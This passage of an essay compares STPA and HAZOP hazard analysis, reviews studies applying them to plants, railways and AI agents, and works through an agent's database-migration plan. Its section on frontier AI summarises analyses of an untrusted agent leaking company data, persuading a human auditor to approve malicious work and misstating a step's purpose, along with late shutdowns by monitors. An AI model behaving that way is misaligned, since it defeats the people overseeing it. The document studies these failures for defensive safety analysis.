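The Moerdijk entries were guesses, but in a few studies real teams have analysed the same system with both STPA and HAZOP. Leveson writes that very few scientific comparisons exist, and each study below has a weakness that limits what we can conclude from its numbers.

### A fertilizer plant and a hydrogen fire

Leveson's preferred comparison, which she summarises in her 2026 paper, is a 2022 paper by Jamal and colleagues on a fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal unit. The unit has both automatic and human controls. A HAZOP team reviewed it before it went into operation. The facilitators had decades of experience, many members knew the design in detail, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team recommended 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, control actions, procedures and conditions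 such as "no flow".

The plant had a hydrogen fire after it started up. One contributing fault involved seal gas, which prevents leaks around moving parts. The valve supplying it should have closed whenever the methanator, a reactor that turns leftover carbon oxides into methane, shut down automatically. The HAZOP team hadn't identified this requirement.

An STPA team then analysed the same unit without being told about the fire, using only information available before the plant started up. Its members had over a decade of experience with STPA but knew the unit less well than the HAZOP team did. They could ask about it only when the analysis raised a question. The team had fewer than half as many people as the HAZOP team and less than half the time. If "time" means hours in meetings, the STPA took less than a quarter of the HAZOP's person-hours.

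Both teams found physical faults such as a blocked valve. According to Leveson, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections that followed it. The researchers also list subjects the HAZOP did not adequately consider, including missing logic in automatic controllers, missing feedback and gaps in procedures or training. One example is a command conflict, in which a single condition triggers an automatic shutdown downstream and also prompts an operator to open a valve.

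The STPA team didn't know about the fire, which makes this a better test than most, but the choice of plant favoured STPA. The HAZOP team had already missed a cause of the fire, so HAZOP could at best tie on that fault. Bringing a HAZOP team to a plant where an STPA team had missed something would have favoured HAZOP instead. The study is good evidence that STPA can find a serious fault that a well-run HAZOP missed, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

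We also don't know how many of the 436 actions the STPA team would have recommended, because Leveson gives no count for STPA. Without one, we can't tell from the study whether a plant could safely drop the HAZOP. Her reference scrambles the authors' names, but they evidently include John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook. So someone who helped develop one of the methods also helped to judge them, though that doesn't make the result wrong.

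*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a Finnish review of methods for analysing control equipment in nuclear plants, describes a similar test by the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body. Analysts applied HAZOP, STPA and several other methods to a real reactor design. They didn't know that an accident had happened at a plant of that design, and only STPA produced a scenario for it. This comparison looks fairer than the fertilizer study if all the analysts finished before anyone compared their results with the accident. But it covers only one accident, and Teikari's source for the result is an introduction to STPA that Leveson co-wrote.

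### Driverless carriers in a container port

Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues (2023), in *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System*, found much less difference between the methods. They work at VTT, a Finnish research centre, and had no part in developing STPA. They studied a concept for driverless shuttle carriers that move containers around a port on roads shared with trucks, manually driven machines, pedestrians and cyclists. One system controls the fleet and sends each carrier the next part of its route, and another controls who may enter the area.

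Three researchers carried out the STPA, and two carried out the HAZOP. Only the leader of the STPA team had used STPA before, while both HAZOP researchers had several years of experience with their method. The teams agreed on a description of the system and its boundaries, exchanging some ideas as they did so, and then worked separately. They took similar amounts of time, so if everyone attended throughout, the STPA took about 50% more labour than the HAZOP.

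The two teams found mostly the same scenarios. Heikkilä and colleagues attribute this mainly to the similarity between STPA's categories and HAZOP's guide words. Many hazards of driverless machines involve late or out-of-order commands, and both lists prompt analysts to look for these. A HAZOP team can also add guide words, which might have helped with a new kind of machine. The researchers considered this but found no guide words for autonomy that would have worked better than STPA's fixed types.

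The researchers did find differences between the methods beyond their checklists. STPA had the familiar advantages of considering context, feedback and systems that cause harm while working as designed. But the STPA team needed a much deeper understanding of its method, and the amount of text sometimes hindered group work. The researchers also found it hard to judge whether the control diagram was complete, because an analyst draws it at a chosen level of abstraction and may leave something out.

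Heikkilä and colleagues deliberately based their comparison on the participants' experience rather than on the number of scenarios or hours. This avoids some bad arithmetic, as the railway study below shows, but readers can't check what "mostly similar" means. The phrase could describe two teams that agreed on 60 per cent of their scenarios or on 95 per cent. The early exchange of ideas may have increased the agreement.

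Heikkilä and colleagues also reviewed earlier comparisons, including three from the process industry and one from urban rail. One of the process industry studies, published by Sultana and colleagues in the *Journal of Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* in 2019, applied STPA to the transfer of liquefied natural gas from one ship to another. Most of the earlier studies found STPA useful, but Heikkilä and colleagues couldn't conclude from them that either method was clearly better or could replace the other. They think STPA complements HAZOP and "can possibly even replace" it, and that the question needs more research.

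### Forty-four entries against four

The master's thesis *SafeT-Next Generation Safety Assessment Framework for Railway* (Hansen, 2018) applies both methods to a new procedure for protecting track workers in Norway. Under the new signalling system planned by Bane NOR, the national railway infrastructure company, workers could no longer block a stretch of line by short-circuiting the track, so they needed another way to keep trains out of a work area. In the new procedure, a safety guard phones the train dispatcher, chooses a function in an app and scans a QR code at the work area. A support system then confirms that the area is secure.

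Hansen organised an STPA workshop on this "secure" function with experts from Bane NOR and two other organisations. They identified 44 unsafe control actions. An earlier HAZOP had listed four safety hazards for the same function. Hansen matched these four hazards with nine of the unsafe control actions and concluded that the results confirmed Leveson's claim that STPA reveals more hazardous scenarios than older methods.

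| Hazard in the HAZOP | Matching entries in the STPA |
|---|---|
| Guard can't use the railway phone | Guard loses the data connection while calling; data connection fails but voice still works |
| Someone has corrupted the QR code | Forged code makes the area unidentifiable; vandalism makes the code unreadable; someone scans a copy without being at the work area |
| Guard scans the wrong code | Guard scans the wrong code |
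| Voice call fails, or the site is too noisy | Dispatcher is unavailable; dispatcher doesn't respond and the guard secures the area anyway; data connection fails but voice still works |

The failed data connection appears twice, so the HAZOP hazards match eight different STPA entries, not nine. The table also shows why 44 against 4 exaggerates the difference. A single HAZOP hazard, the corrupted code, covers three STPA entries. Some STPA entries, such as vandalism and a lost data connection, aren't unsafe control actions as the handbook defines them but causes, which belong in step four. Hansen also counted only the hazards that the HAZOP report listed under "secure", leaving out its general hazards and those concerning reliability, availability and maintenance.

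The HAZOP team, however, had thought of noise at the work site, which the STPA workshop had not. Hansen also compared the STPA with an earlier FMEA and matched seven of the FMEA's eight failure modes with 14 STPA entries. The STPA workshop had missed the eighth, an app that won't let the guard select the call function. She found that both older analyses proposed more detailed remedies than the STPA, although the HAZOP team had no remedy for scanning the wrong code.

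The overlap allows a rough check on Crawley's idea of treating each look at a system as a trial with some chance of success. In STPA terms, the HAZOP team had found nine things, the eight matched entries and the noise. The STPA workshop found eight of those nine, or 89 per cent, while the HAZOP team had found eight of the workshop's 44, or 18 per cent. If the two searches were independent, these figures would estimate each one's chance of finding any given problem. The share of all problems that the HAZOP would add after the STPA is then

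(1 − 0.89) × 0.18 ≈ 0.02,

and the share that the STPA would add after the HAZOP is

(1 − 0.18) × 0.89 ≈ 0.73.

These figures strongly favour STPA, but the searches were probably not independent. The STPA workshop came second, its participants came from organisations involved in the earlier analyses, and Skogvang, who co-wrote the HAZOP report, also co-supervised the thesis. If the participants remembered the HAZOP's findings, the 89 per cent is too high and the HAZOP's contribution looks too small. The uneven way of counting also makes the 18 per cent less reliable.

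The entries left after Hansen removed those that existing or planned safeguards already covered are a better argument for STPA. She lists eight, though elsewhere in the thesis she gives the number as 16. They include a guard who phones before reaching the work area, a guard who scans the code twice so that the confirmation comes too early, and a confirmation that arrives too late. None of the eight matches any of the four HAZOP hazards, and only three match the FMEA. So the STPA workshop's extra entries weren't all trivial or duplicates.

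The order of the analyses may explain this, though. The planned safeguards came from Bane NOR and the experts, who had already seen the HAZOP. If they had planned safeguards against the hazards it found, those hazards would have dropped off Hansen's list, leaving mainly new ones. Any second analysis would benefit in the same way. Several of the eight also concern timing, which HAZOP's "early" and "late" would prompt a team to consider too.

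A method that produces more findings doesn't necessarily produce more important ones. Teikari describes a thesis by Song, who applied STPA to a shutdown system at the Darlington nuclear plant in Canada and compared the results with an existing FMEA. Song found more hazards, failure modes and causal factors with STPA, but none of the additional findings was particularly significant.

### Inexperienced analysts, and the opposite bias

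Leveson complains that published comparisons usually compare expert HAZOP teams with inexperienced STPA teams, who then do the STPA badly, and that the systems are often very simple. The first complaint fits the Finnish study, where only one of the three STPA researchers had used the method before, and probably the Norwegian one, which introduced STPA to a railway industry that had barely tried it. Teikari rates the expertise needed as "high" for STPA and "medium" for HAZOP, where only the leader needs to know the method well.

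If Leveson is right, the Finnish result understates STPA, because a team of near-beginners did about as well as two experienced HAZOP analysts. But inexperience can also make STPA look better. Participants in the Norwegian workshop recorded causes as unsafe control actions, which lengthened the list, and Hansen judged the methods largely by the length of the list. A skilled STPA analyst would probably have produced fewer entries for the same problems.

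The complaint also makes STPA hard to test if the method's supporters raise it only against unfavourable results. A fair rule would be to set the required experience before a study begins. If STPA has an advantage only after years of practice, a company whose staff have had a week's training should give more weight to the Finnish study than to the fertilizer one. Leveson herself says that researchers still need to study how well these analyses can be done by trained analysts and what they cost compared with HAZOP.

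Comparisons by people with an interest in STPA have the opposite bias. Teikari warned in 2014 that there was little experience with the method outside applications that Leveson or her students had directly contributed to. Involving a method's developers solves the problem of inexperience but introduces partiality. In *STPA vs. HAZOP vs. FTA vs. FMEA*, a set of slides about a cooling system, Thomas (2020) says in a disclaimer that the STPA results are "selected to show key differences between methods". That is reasonable for teaching, but such examples are a poor basis for estimating how often STPA finds more.

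Choosing a system because HAZOP had failed there, as in the fertilizer study, has a similar effect even if everyone works honestly. Researchers' decisions about what to publish may add to it. A team that tries STPA on a plant with a good HAZOP and learns nothing new has less reason to write a paper than a team that finds the cause of a fire. I suspect this matters more than deliberate favouritism, but there are too few studies here to show it.

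### Which kind of HAZOP, and which part of the method?

None of the three main studies used procedural HAZOP as Bridges and Clark describe it, with guide words applied to each written step. The fertilizer plant had an equipment HAZOP, although some of its recommendations concerned procedures. The Finnish team reviewed a concept for machines and their control systems. The Norwegian "secure" function comes closest to a written procedure because the guard follows a fixed sequence, but the HAZOP report lists hazards for the function as a whole rather than for each step.

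One gap in the fertilizer HAZOP was in "human procedures or training", the kind of gap that a step-by-step review using the guide word "missing" is meant to find. A procedural HAZOP of the fertilizer unit might have reduced the difference between the two teams' results, though it would probably have helped less with conflicts between automatic controllers.

Startups and maintenance would be good periods for comparing STPA with procedural HAZOP. AIChE's *Identifying Hazards for the Transient Operating State* (2022), an abstract for a chemical engineering conference, argues that STPA suits these periods because the analyst works from a diagram of who controls what during a startup, instead of from the procedures or piping drawings. It adds that HAZOP and what-if reviews won't give the same perspective, but it offers no results from two teams to support this argument.

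The studies also can't isolate the effect of the word list. The STPA teams were made up of different people and, besides a different list, had a control diagram, a list of hazards to check against and a search for causes in step four. Any of these could explain a difference in findings.

An STPA analyst could record the seal gas valve fault as "does not close the seal gas valve when the methanator has shut down", which is the type "not provided", and a HAZOP team could record it under "no" or "missing". The hard part was connecting the valve with the methanator. The STPA team may have done that by drawing the diagram, by asking what the automatic controller needed to know, or because one of its members was unusually alert. Leveson doesn't say which.

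Heikkilä and colleagues come closest to separating these influences. They attribute the similar findings to the similar lists and the differences to the methods' different theories of accidents. If they are right, swapping one list for the other would change little, and most of STPA's advantage would come from the diagram and from checking actions against hazards instead of the design. Their explanation is plausible and fits the other two studies, but it is five researchers' judgment of their own work, and they didn't test it by giving one team the other's list.

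Each study used only one team per method, so even a large difference in results could come from the teams. Two HAZOP teams reviewing the same unit would produce different worksheets, and none of the studies measured the size of this variation.

An experiment to compare the lists alone would need several teams of similar skill, all given the same written steps, system description and hazards. Some would use STPA's four types and others the procedural guide words. After a first pass, half of each group would switch lists and the other half would review the steps again with their original list, to show how much people find just by looking again. People who didn't know which list each entry came from would then merge the duplicates and judge which of the remaining problems were serious. The steps would need to include some known faults, chosen before anyone knew whether either method would find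 them.

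## How have these checklists been used on AI systems?

Nobody seems to have run an experiment like that on the plans of AI agents. Researchers have repeatedly applied STPA to AI systems in the past two years, but nearly always to a system's design. They have hardly used HAZOP on them.

In the database example, someone reviewing the agent's design would ask whether anyone could stop it halfway through a move, and how they would know when to do so. That single review would cover every plan the agent might propose. Someone reviewing a plan would ask whether this particular plan deletes the original too early. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to check agents built on large language models (LLMs), describes three points at which software can check an agent. It can examine the whole plan before the agent acts, each action just before the agent takes it, or the record afterwards.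 Only the first lets a reviewer reject the whole plan before any irreversible step, but it needs a complete plan. The second works when an agent makes up its plan as it goes, but it can't cover actions the agent hasn't generated yet.

### Stopping an agent too late

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyses a published scenario in which an AI company lets a language model agent run research experiments on its secret code without knowing whether the agent is trustworthy. The safeguards include a weaker but trusted model that looks for suspicious work, a person who audits what it flags, and a team that can shut the agent down. The paper represents all the safeguards as controllers. It starts from 18 hazards and concentrates on one, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company.

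The table below paraphrases his entries for two of the control actions.

| Type | Safety team shuts the agent down | Software requests a human audit |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No shutdown when data is leaking | No request, though the work is suspicious enough to need one |
| Provided | Shutdown when nothing has leaked | The auditor reports that malicious work is trustworthy |
| Wrong timing | Shutdown comes late, after an attempted leak | Request comes after the suspicious work has already run |
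| Wrong duration | Shutdown lasts too long after the investigation | Request stays open too long and causes a bottleneck |

One of these entries isn't an unsafe control action under the handbook's rules. When the auditor passes malicious work, the software's request was correct, and the unsafe action is the auditor's approval. Another of Mylius's entries is a memory reset that the software orders but doesn't work, which belongs in step four under the 2018 handbook. Both are among the four entries he chose to examine further, so they weren't trivial. A strict analyst should still have found both problems, but elsewhere in the analysis.

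The causes Mylius found mostly involve people and organisations. The safety team might notice an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because the company wants urgent research finished and security staff lack the authority to insist. An auditor might approve malicious work because the agent has persuaded them to, which requires both a channel for persuasion and a persuadable auditor. Mylius says the published safety argument for this scenario would be stronger if it addressed such causes. But that argument was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it was easier than finding gaps in a HAZOP would have been. He accepts that other systematic methods might have reached similar results.

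*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) studies a coding agent inside a typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents. Its diagram has three controllers: a safety and security team, a software engineer, and the agent. The unsafe control action it emphasises is again a late one, in which the safety team shuts down the agent after it has already produced harmful output. The team may have recognised the problem in time but waited for internal approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue. Public documents suggested a monitoring delay of about 30 minutes, which is long for a program that can change code in seconds.

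Both analyses identify a late shutdown, but they may not confirm each other independently, because Carlucci and colleagues cite Mylius's paper and thank him for his comments. They also say that other analysts could draw different diagrams from the same documents and find different hazards. Neither study checked its findings against a company's internal records.

Carlucci and colleagues considered HAZOP but rejected it because it assumes well-defined parts, each with a clear purpose, and no adversary. The objection is fair for a whole company, where nobody has written down what each part should do at each moment. It is weaker for an agent's plan, which is already a list of steps, although a deceptive agent could misstate a step's purpose.

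One warning that applies directly to plan review comes from a different method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which traces how ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident. When a coding agent submits changes with an explanation, even a careful reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm the agent's stated purpose instead of judging the code independently. Neither the STPA types nor the guide words cover the order in which a reviewer reads the code and explanation.

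### From a calendar leak to a rule

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller system, a calendar agent that resolves clashes between appointments. It has three tools, for listing events, changing events and sending emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email explaining why.

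Doshi and colleagues adapt the first steps of STPA. They list the people affected, write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The colleagues value timely news, so another is a late notification. From these losses they derive two requirements, that emails must contain only essential details and that the agent must promptly tell every attendee about a change. They then make each requirement precise enough for a program to check:

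- no email may contain information that is private to someone other than its recipient, including anything derived from private information;
- each call to the tool that changes an event must be followed directly by one email to every attendee.

A program separate from the agent would intercept each tool call and apply four kinds of rule. It would block some calls, require others, let harmless ones through without asking, and refer doubtful ones to the user. The last two rules are meant to spare users from constant requests for approval, which people soon learn to approve without reading. Tools would also have to label their data as private or public, because the program can't block leaks of private data that isn't labeled.

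They didn't use the four types, although the two rules correspond to some of them. The first prevents an email from going out in a form it shouldn't ("provided"), and the second prevents a missing, late or out-of-order email. Running through the types might have improved the second rule. Taken literally, it requires an email announcing the change whenever the agent calls the tool, even if the calendar rejects the change. An analyst who asked when *providing* the email would be unsafe could well have thought of that case.

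Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in Alloy, a modelling language whose analyser searches every sequence of events up to a set length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them it found none, and useful sequences such as rescheduling a meeting and notifying people remained possible. The guarantee applies only to a model of the agent, and the program that would intercept real calls is still future work. The analysis concerns the design, but the rules would act on each action as the agent takes it, which makes rules against omissions awkward to enforce. A program can refuse a forbidden email, but if the agent changes an event and then stops without notifying anyone, there is no next call to intercept.

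### Lists rewritten for machine learning

*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) encourages ordinary software developers to use STPA, with a chatbot that recommends hiking trails as its example. It expands the four unsafe control action types into six prompts by splitting the third and fourth in two each. The analyst asks whether an action could be absent, incorrect, mistimed, in the wrong sequence, prolonged or stopped early.

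In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a delivery drone controlled by a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. Such a network turns sensor readings directly into movements, so there are no separate commands to put on a control diagram. The researchers instead divided the mission into phases (flying to the area, avoiding obstacles, and landing) and sorted the unsafe behaviour in each phase into four categories of their own.

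| STPA type | Hong and colleagues | Senczyszyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Absent | Missing |
| Provided | Incorrect | Inappropriate for the context; wrong magnitude |
| Wrong timing or order | Mistimed; wrong sequence | Delayed or premature |
| Wrong duration | Prolonged; stopped early | None |

"Incorrect" is narrower than "provided", much like HAZOP's "step performed wrong", so an analyst using it could miss correctly executed braking during a normal takeoff. "Inappropriate" still accounts for context. The drone list also has a separate entry for magnitude, which Mallya wanted. It has none for duration, presumably because the network chooses a new movement at every instant, so no command lasts.

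Dividing a mission into phases makes STPA more like a procedural HAZOP, since the analysts go through a sequence. But the categories play a smaller role here than in a usual STPA, because Senczyszyn and colleagues look for unsafe behaviour by running the drone in simulation and disturbing it with sensor noise, slow motors or winds of up to 40 miles an hour. They use the results to guide further training, so a drone that lands badly in wind gets more practice in wind. They don't claim that this proves the drone safe.

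Hong and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o for much of the listing. Starting from 20 groups of people affected by the trail chatbot, they arrived at 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. GPT-4o produced the hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, then merged them into 50 under human supervision. Leveson and Thomas recommend seven to ten hazards, and some of the 50 are not hazards in their sense. For example, "System lacks a centralized dashboard" describes a missing control, not a dangerous state. Still, Hong and colleagues say they would not have thought of some of the other hazards without the exercise, such as recommending a trail through an ecologically sensitive area.

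The researchers applied the six prompts to one control action, in which data scientists change the chatbot's model or its instructions. The data scientists might upgrade too early, without checking how the new model works with the trail database, or too late, because they have too much data to go through. The researchers also used the prompts to find a weakness in their own monitoring plan, which didn't require anyone to check the dashboard regularly or prevent people from giving up after too many notifications. The analysis covers only design, and the researchers present it as an illustration, without comparing it against experts.

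### How good are language models as STPA analysts?

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report the most favourable figures in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They gave GPT-4o the handbook's control diagram for the aircraft brakes, a list of losses and hazards, the four types and some worked examples, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions, then 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated the results.

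| | Correct and useful | Correct but useless | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe control actions | 39 | 6 | 5 |
| Loss scenarios | 49 | 1 | 0 |

Earlier results were worse. According to Raeisdanaei and colleagues, Diemert and Weber found fewer than half of a model's answers correct, and a later study of ChatGPT with GPT-4 found about half correct. In *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried ChatGPT on an emergency braking system and on electricity demand management, and concluded that it may be inadequate without human intervention. Part of the improvement may come from using a newer model and showing it the whole diagram, since an earlier team gave its model one control action at a time.

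The result of 49 out of 50 is hard to believe, though. The handbook uses other systems as examples, and the researchers left hazards from those examples in the list, so 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned hazards unrelated to aircraft brakes, such as a communication error that prevents a satellite from collecting data. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, but Raeisdanaei and colleagues define an incorrect scenario as one that doesn't pertain to the system or its environment. By that definition, only 27 of the 50, or 54 per cent, would count as successes, which is close to the earlier results. The prompt is partly responsible for the irrelevant scenarios, since it mentioned the satellite.

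The figure for unsafe control actions is more reliable, because each one had to involve a command on the diagram. But the brake example is public, and Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o may have seen it in training. One of its first answers was that Autobrake brakes during the takeoff roll, which is UCA-2 in the handbook. The ratings also measure only how many answers were good, not how many problems GPT-4o missed, which matters more for a safety review.

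### A slot for every type

Software can at least prevent a language model from skipping one of the four types of unsafe control action. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026) built a tool in which the model proposes the losses, hazards and control diagram. Ordinary code then creates four slots for each control action, one per type, and the model must fill each slot with an unsafe control action or a reason why the type doesn't apply.

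This makes the analysis complete relative to the diagram, but the model still draws the diagram. Tetteh and colleagues ran five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 in between. GPT-4o must therefore have listed fewer control actions or marked more slots not applicable. Filling the slots doesn't establish which model was right, and a higher count isn't necessarily better. In one run, eight of DeepSeek's answers broke off partway, and the tool recorded them as not applicable. The tool logs this, but a hurried reader could take those entries to mean there was no hazard.

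Tetteh and colleagues then applied STPA to the tool itself. The controllers were the language model, the code that checks its output, the part that compares answers from several models, the gate that controls whether a report can go out, and the engineer on call. Unsafe control actions included sending a report with unresolved errors and using a model without logging the call. Someone could also tamper with the system description to steer the analysis. They used these findings to write eight rules for operating the tool, in addition to 21 for the analyses it produces.

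The study tested whether language models would arrive at the same rules by analysing the tool. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 rules and all eight operating rules, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight. Claude Opus 4.8 is the newest model named in these studies, and the gap suggests that results with GPT-4o understate what current models can do.

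This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models had all 29 rules in their instructions during the analysis. They weren't just copying, since the same instructions produced almost no matches to the operating rules on the emergency braking system. Over three runs, the weaker pair matched more of the eight operating rules without instructions (4.7 on average) than with all of them (3.0). But that difference makes it unclear what a match measures. A program counted the matches by searching for key phrases, and its agreement with a language model used as a second judge was only 0.39 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. No human expert rated the hazards.

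Their other test had a clearer result. They gave the tool's model 20 requests designed to provoke bad analysis, such as inventing a safety standard or leaving out one of the four types. The 21 rules raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no noticeable difference. Specific instructions about the method seem worth writing for anyone using a language model as a reviewer.

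### Language models and HAZOP worksheets

The results for HAZOP are less encouraging. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini the same plant diagram and prompt and asked each for a complete worksheet. All four models' worksheets closely resembled one that experts had prepared, with similarity scores above 86 per cent, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which 7 to 13 would have been valid if its share fell within that range.

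The two measures probably disagree because HAZOP worksheets use a small, repetitive vocabulary. A row about "no flow" caused by a closed valve looks much like any other, whether or not that valve could stop that flow. The models also relied heavily on procedural safeguards, such as telling operators to check something, and proposed too few of other kinds.

These percentages don't show that language models are better at STPA than at HAZOP. Lee and colleagues' models had to do the whole analysis from a drawing, while GPT-4o started with the losses, hazards and control diagram already worked out for a textbook example. Raeisdanaei and colleagues believe that STPA's more systematic structure suits language models better, but nobody has tested this by having one model apply both methods to the same system.

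In most later work, the models write drafts for experts. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, report generating about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes. They relied on experts' impressions of the quality because few industrial worksheets are available for comparison. Checking the rows at one minute each would take an expert more than three hours, so the time saved depends largely on how many are worth keeping. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, also aimed at the early stages of a study, using more elaborate prompts on a deployable water production system. In all these studies the models analysed the design of physical equipment.

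### Has anyone put guide words to an agent's plan?

Apparently nobody has published a procedural HAZOP of an AI agent's plan. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) only lists HAZOP in a catalogue of strategies for managing the risks of systems built on language models. *Proactive safety reasoning in human-robot collaboration in disassembly* (Alenjareghi, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to checking a task as it happens. It uses a language model with STPA and FMEA, but not HAZOP, to assess the risks when people and robots take products apart together, and it presents this as real-time analysis.

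The method closest to guide words is *VerifyLLM* (2025), which checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. A language model goes through the plan one action at a time, looking at up to five actions on either side. It checks whether the action is in the right place, is needed for the task, and fits a formal statement of the task's requirements. It then keeps the action, moves it, removes it or adds to it. In a tea-making example, the model found redundant steps and steps in the wrong order.

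This resembles a procedural HAZOP with three or four guide words. The first check corresponds to "out of sequence", the second to "as well as", and adding to the plan partly covers "missing". No check covers amounts or duration, and the checks could miss a mismatch between two steps more than five apart.

The more important difference is that *VerifyLLM* checks whether a plan is a good way to do the task, not what would happen if a step went wrong. If the copy is good, the database move works just as well without checking it, so a reviewer looking for unnecessary steps might remove the check. "Skip" would instead lead a reviewer to ask what happens if the copy is bad and nobody checks it.

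## What does each checklist find in the same agent plan?

The following example is invented. An online shop asks an AI agent to change its table of customers so that no two customers can have the same membership number. The agent proposes seven steps:

1. Back up the table.
2. Restore the backup to a temporary test copy and check it.
3. Stop writes, so that customers can browse but can't place orders or change their details.
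4. Convert the table by copying it in batches into a new table that has the new rule, then put the new table in the old one's place.
5. Check the result.
6. Allow writes.
7. Delete the old table two weeks later.

The agent expects step 4 to take 15 minutes and step 5 to take five, so customers would be unable to order for 20 minutes.

Two other controllers are involved. A staff member reads the plan and approves all seven steps before the agent starts. A scheduled job, a small program that runs every night, deletes any backup more than seven days old. The shop also makes nightly backups, but only of the tables its website is using, so after step 4 they include the new table and not the old one.

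How some steps behave depends on the software. Percona's *pt-online-schema-change* manual describes a tool that converts tables in much this way in MySQL, and PostgreSQL's *PG_RESTORE(1)* manual describes a program that restores PostgreSQL backups. A real shop would probably use only one of these two database systems, but both manuals describe behaviour that a reviewer could easily miss.

### Hazards and question counts

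The shop wants to avoid two losses, the loss of customer data and an outage of more than 30 minutes. Three hazards could lead to them:

- **Lost fallback:** within a month of the change, no usable copy remains of the customer data as it was before.
- **Faulty table:** the live table has missing or wrong customer records.
- **Long stop:** writes are still off after the planned 20 minutes.

Stopping writes is not a hazard in itself, because the plan requires it. Leveson and Thomas make the same point about an aircraft being in flight, which could lead to a loss but is not a state anyone wants to prevent.

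The lists produce different numbers of questions for this plan.

| List | Calculation | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two-word HAZOP | 7 steps × 2 | 14 |
| Long HAZOP set | 7 steps × 8 = 56, less 3 for "more" and 6 for "part of" | 47 |
| Four types, for the agent | 7 steps × 4 = 28, less 3 for duration | 25 |
| Four types, for the approver and the nightly job | 2 actions × 4 = 8, less 2 for duration | 6 |

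Neither "more" nor the duration type applies to steps 3, 6 and 7, which are simple on/off commands. "Part of" applies only to step 2, the one step that explicitly combines two actions. A HAZOP leader who split every step into its verbs would have a longer list.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to recheck any type they have marked as not applicable, which is worthwhile for step 3. The agent might stop writes by holding a lock that lasts only as long as its database connection. The action would then have a duration, and if the connection dropped during the conversion, customers could start writing again. This would bring the agent's total to 26 questions.

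### What both lists find

The two-word form gives the following answers.

| Step | Not performed | Performed wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Back up | No backup exists | Backup leaves out some customers |
| 2. Restore and check | Nobody notices a bad backup | Agent takes a restore with serious errors for a good one |
| 3. Stop writes | Customers change their details during the copy | Agent stops writes to the wrong database |
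| 4. Convert | Step 7 may delete the only table | Conversion stops halfway |
| 5. Check the result | Faulty table goes live | Agent checks only a few rows |
| 6. Allow writes | Customers can't order | Agent allows writes before the check |
| 7. Delete the old table | Old table takes up space | Agent deletes the new table |

Thirteen of the 14 answers could lead to one of the hazards. The exception is leaving the old table in place.

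The four types also make the skipped backup check easy to find, as "does not check the backup before converting the table". However, a HAZOP reviewer could miss it by following Bridges and Clark's advice to treat checks only as safeguards, because no guide word prompts the reviewer to consider what happens if the agent skips a safeguard. Nothing else in this plan would reveal a bad backup, so the reviewer should analyse the check as a step.

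Carrying out the check badly is just as dangerous. By default, PostgreSQL's restore program continues after an error and reports the number of errors at the end. An agent that checked only whether the restore had finished could therefore approve a backup with missing data. The error count may not help much either. A message on the PostgreSQL mailing list describes a restore with 1,488 ignored errors, apparently mostly failed attempts to delete things that didn't exist. The writer concedes that so many errors can hide a more significant one, but doesn't think this is a big problem in practice because genuine errors appear after the harmless ones. An agent could avoid having to interpret the count by using the option that stops the restore at the first error.

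Both lists also lead to a conversion that stops halfway. The long HAZOP set has it under "less", and the four types have it under wrong duration. Neither list gives the consequence, which depends on the tool. If copying fails, Percona's tool by default deletes the unfinished new table and leaves the original alone, so the customer data is safe but the agent has to start again. Suppose the copy fails after 14 minutes. Writes would then be off for

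14 + 15 + 5 = 34 minutes,

which is over the limit. The tool can resume from the last completed batch, which would bring the total back to about 20 minutes, but only if the failed run had three particular options set. A reviewer who asks about a halfway stop before the agent starts can add those options to the plan.

### Reordered steps, extra effects and wrong targets

"Out of sequence" and STPA's wrong order both directly prompt a reviewer to consider reordered steps. For example, the agent might allow writes, or delete the old table, before checking the new table. In the two-word form, order appears only in the definition of "performed wrong", so a reviewer is a little more likely to miss these cases.

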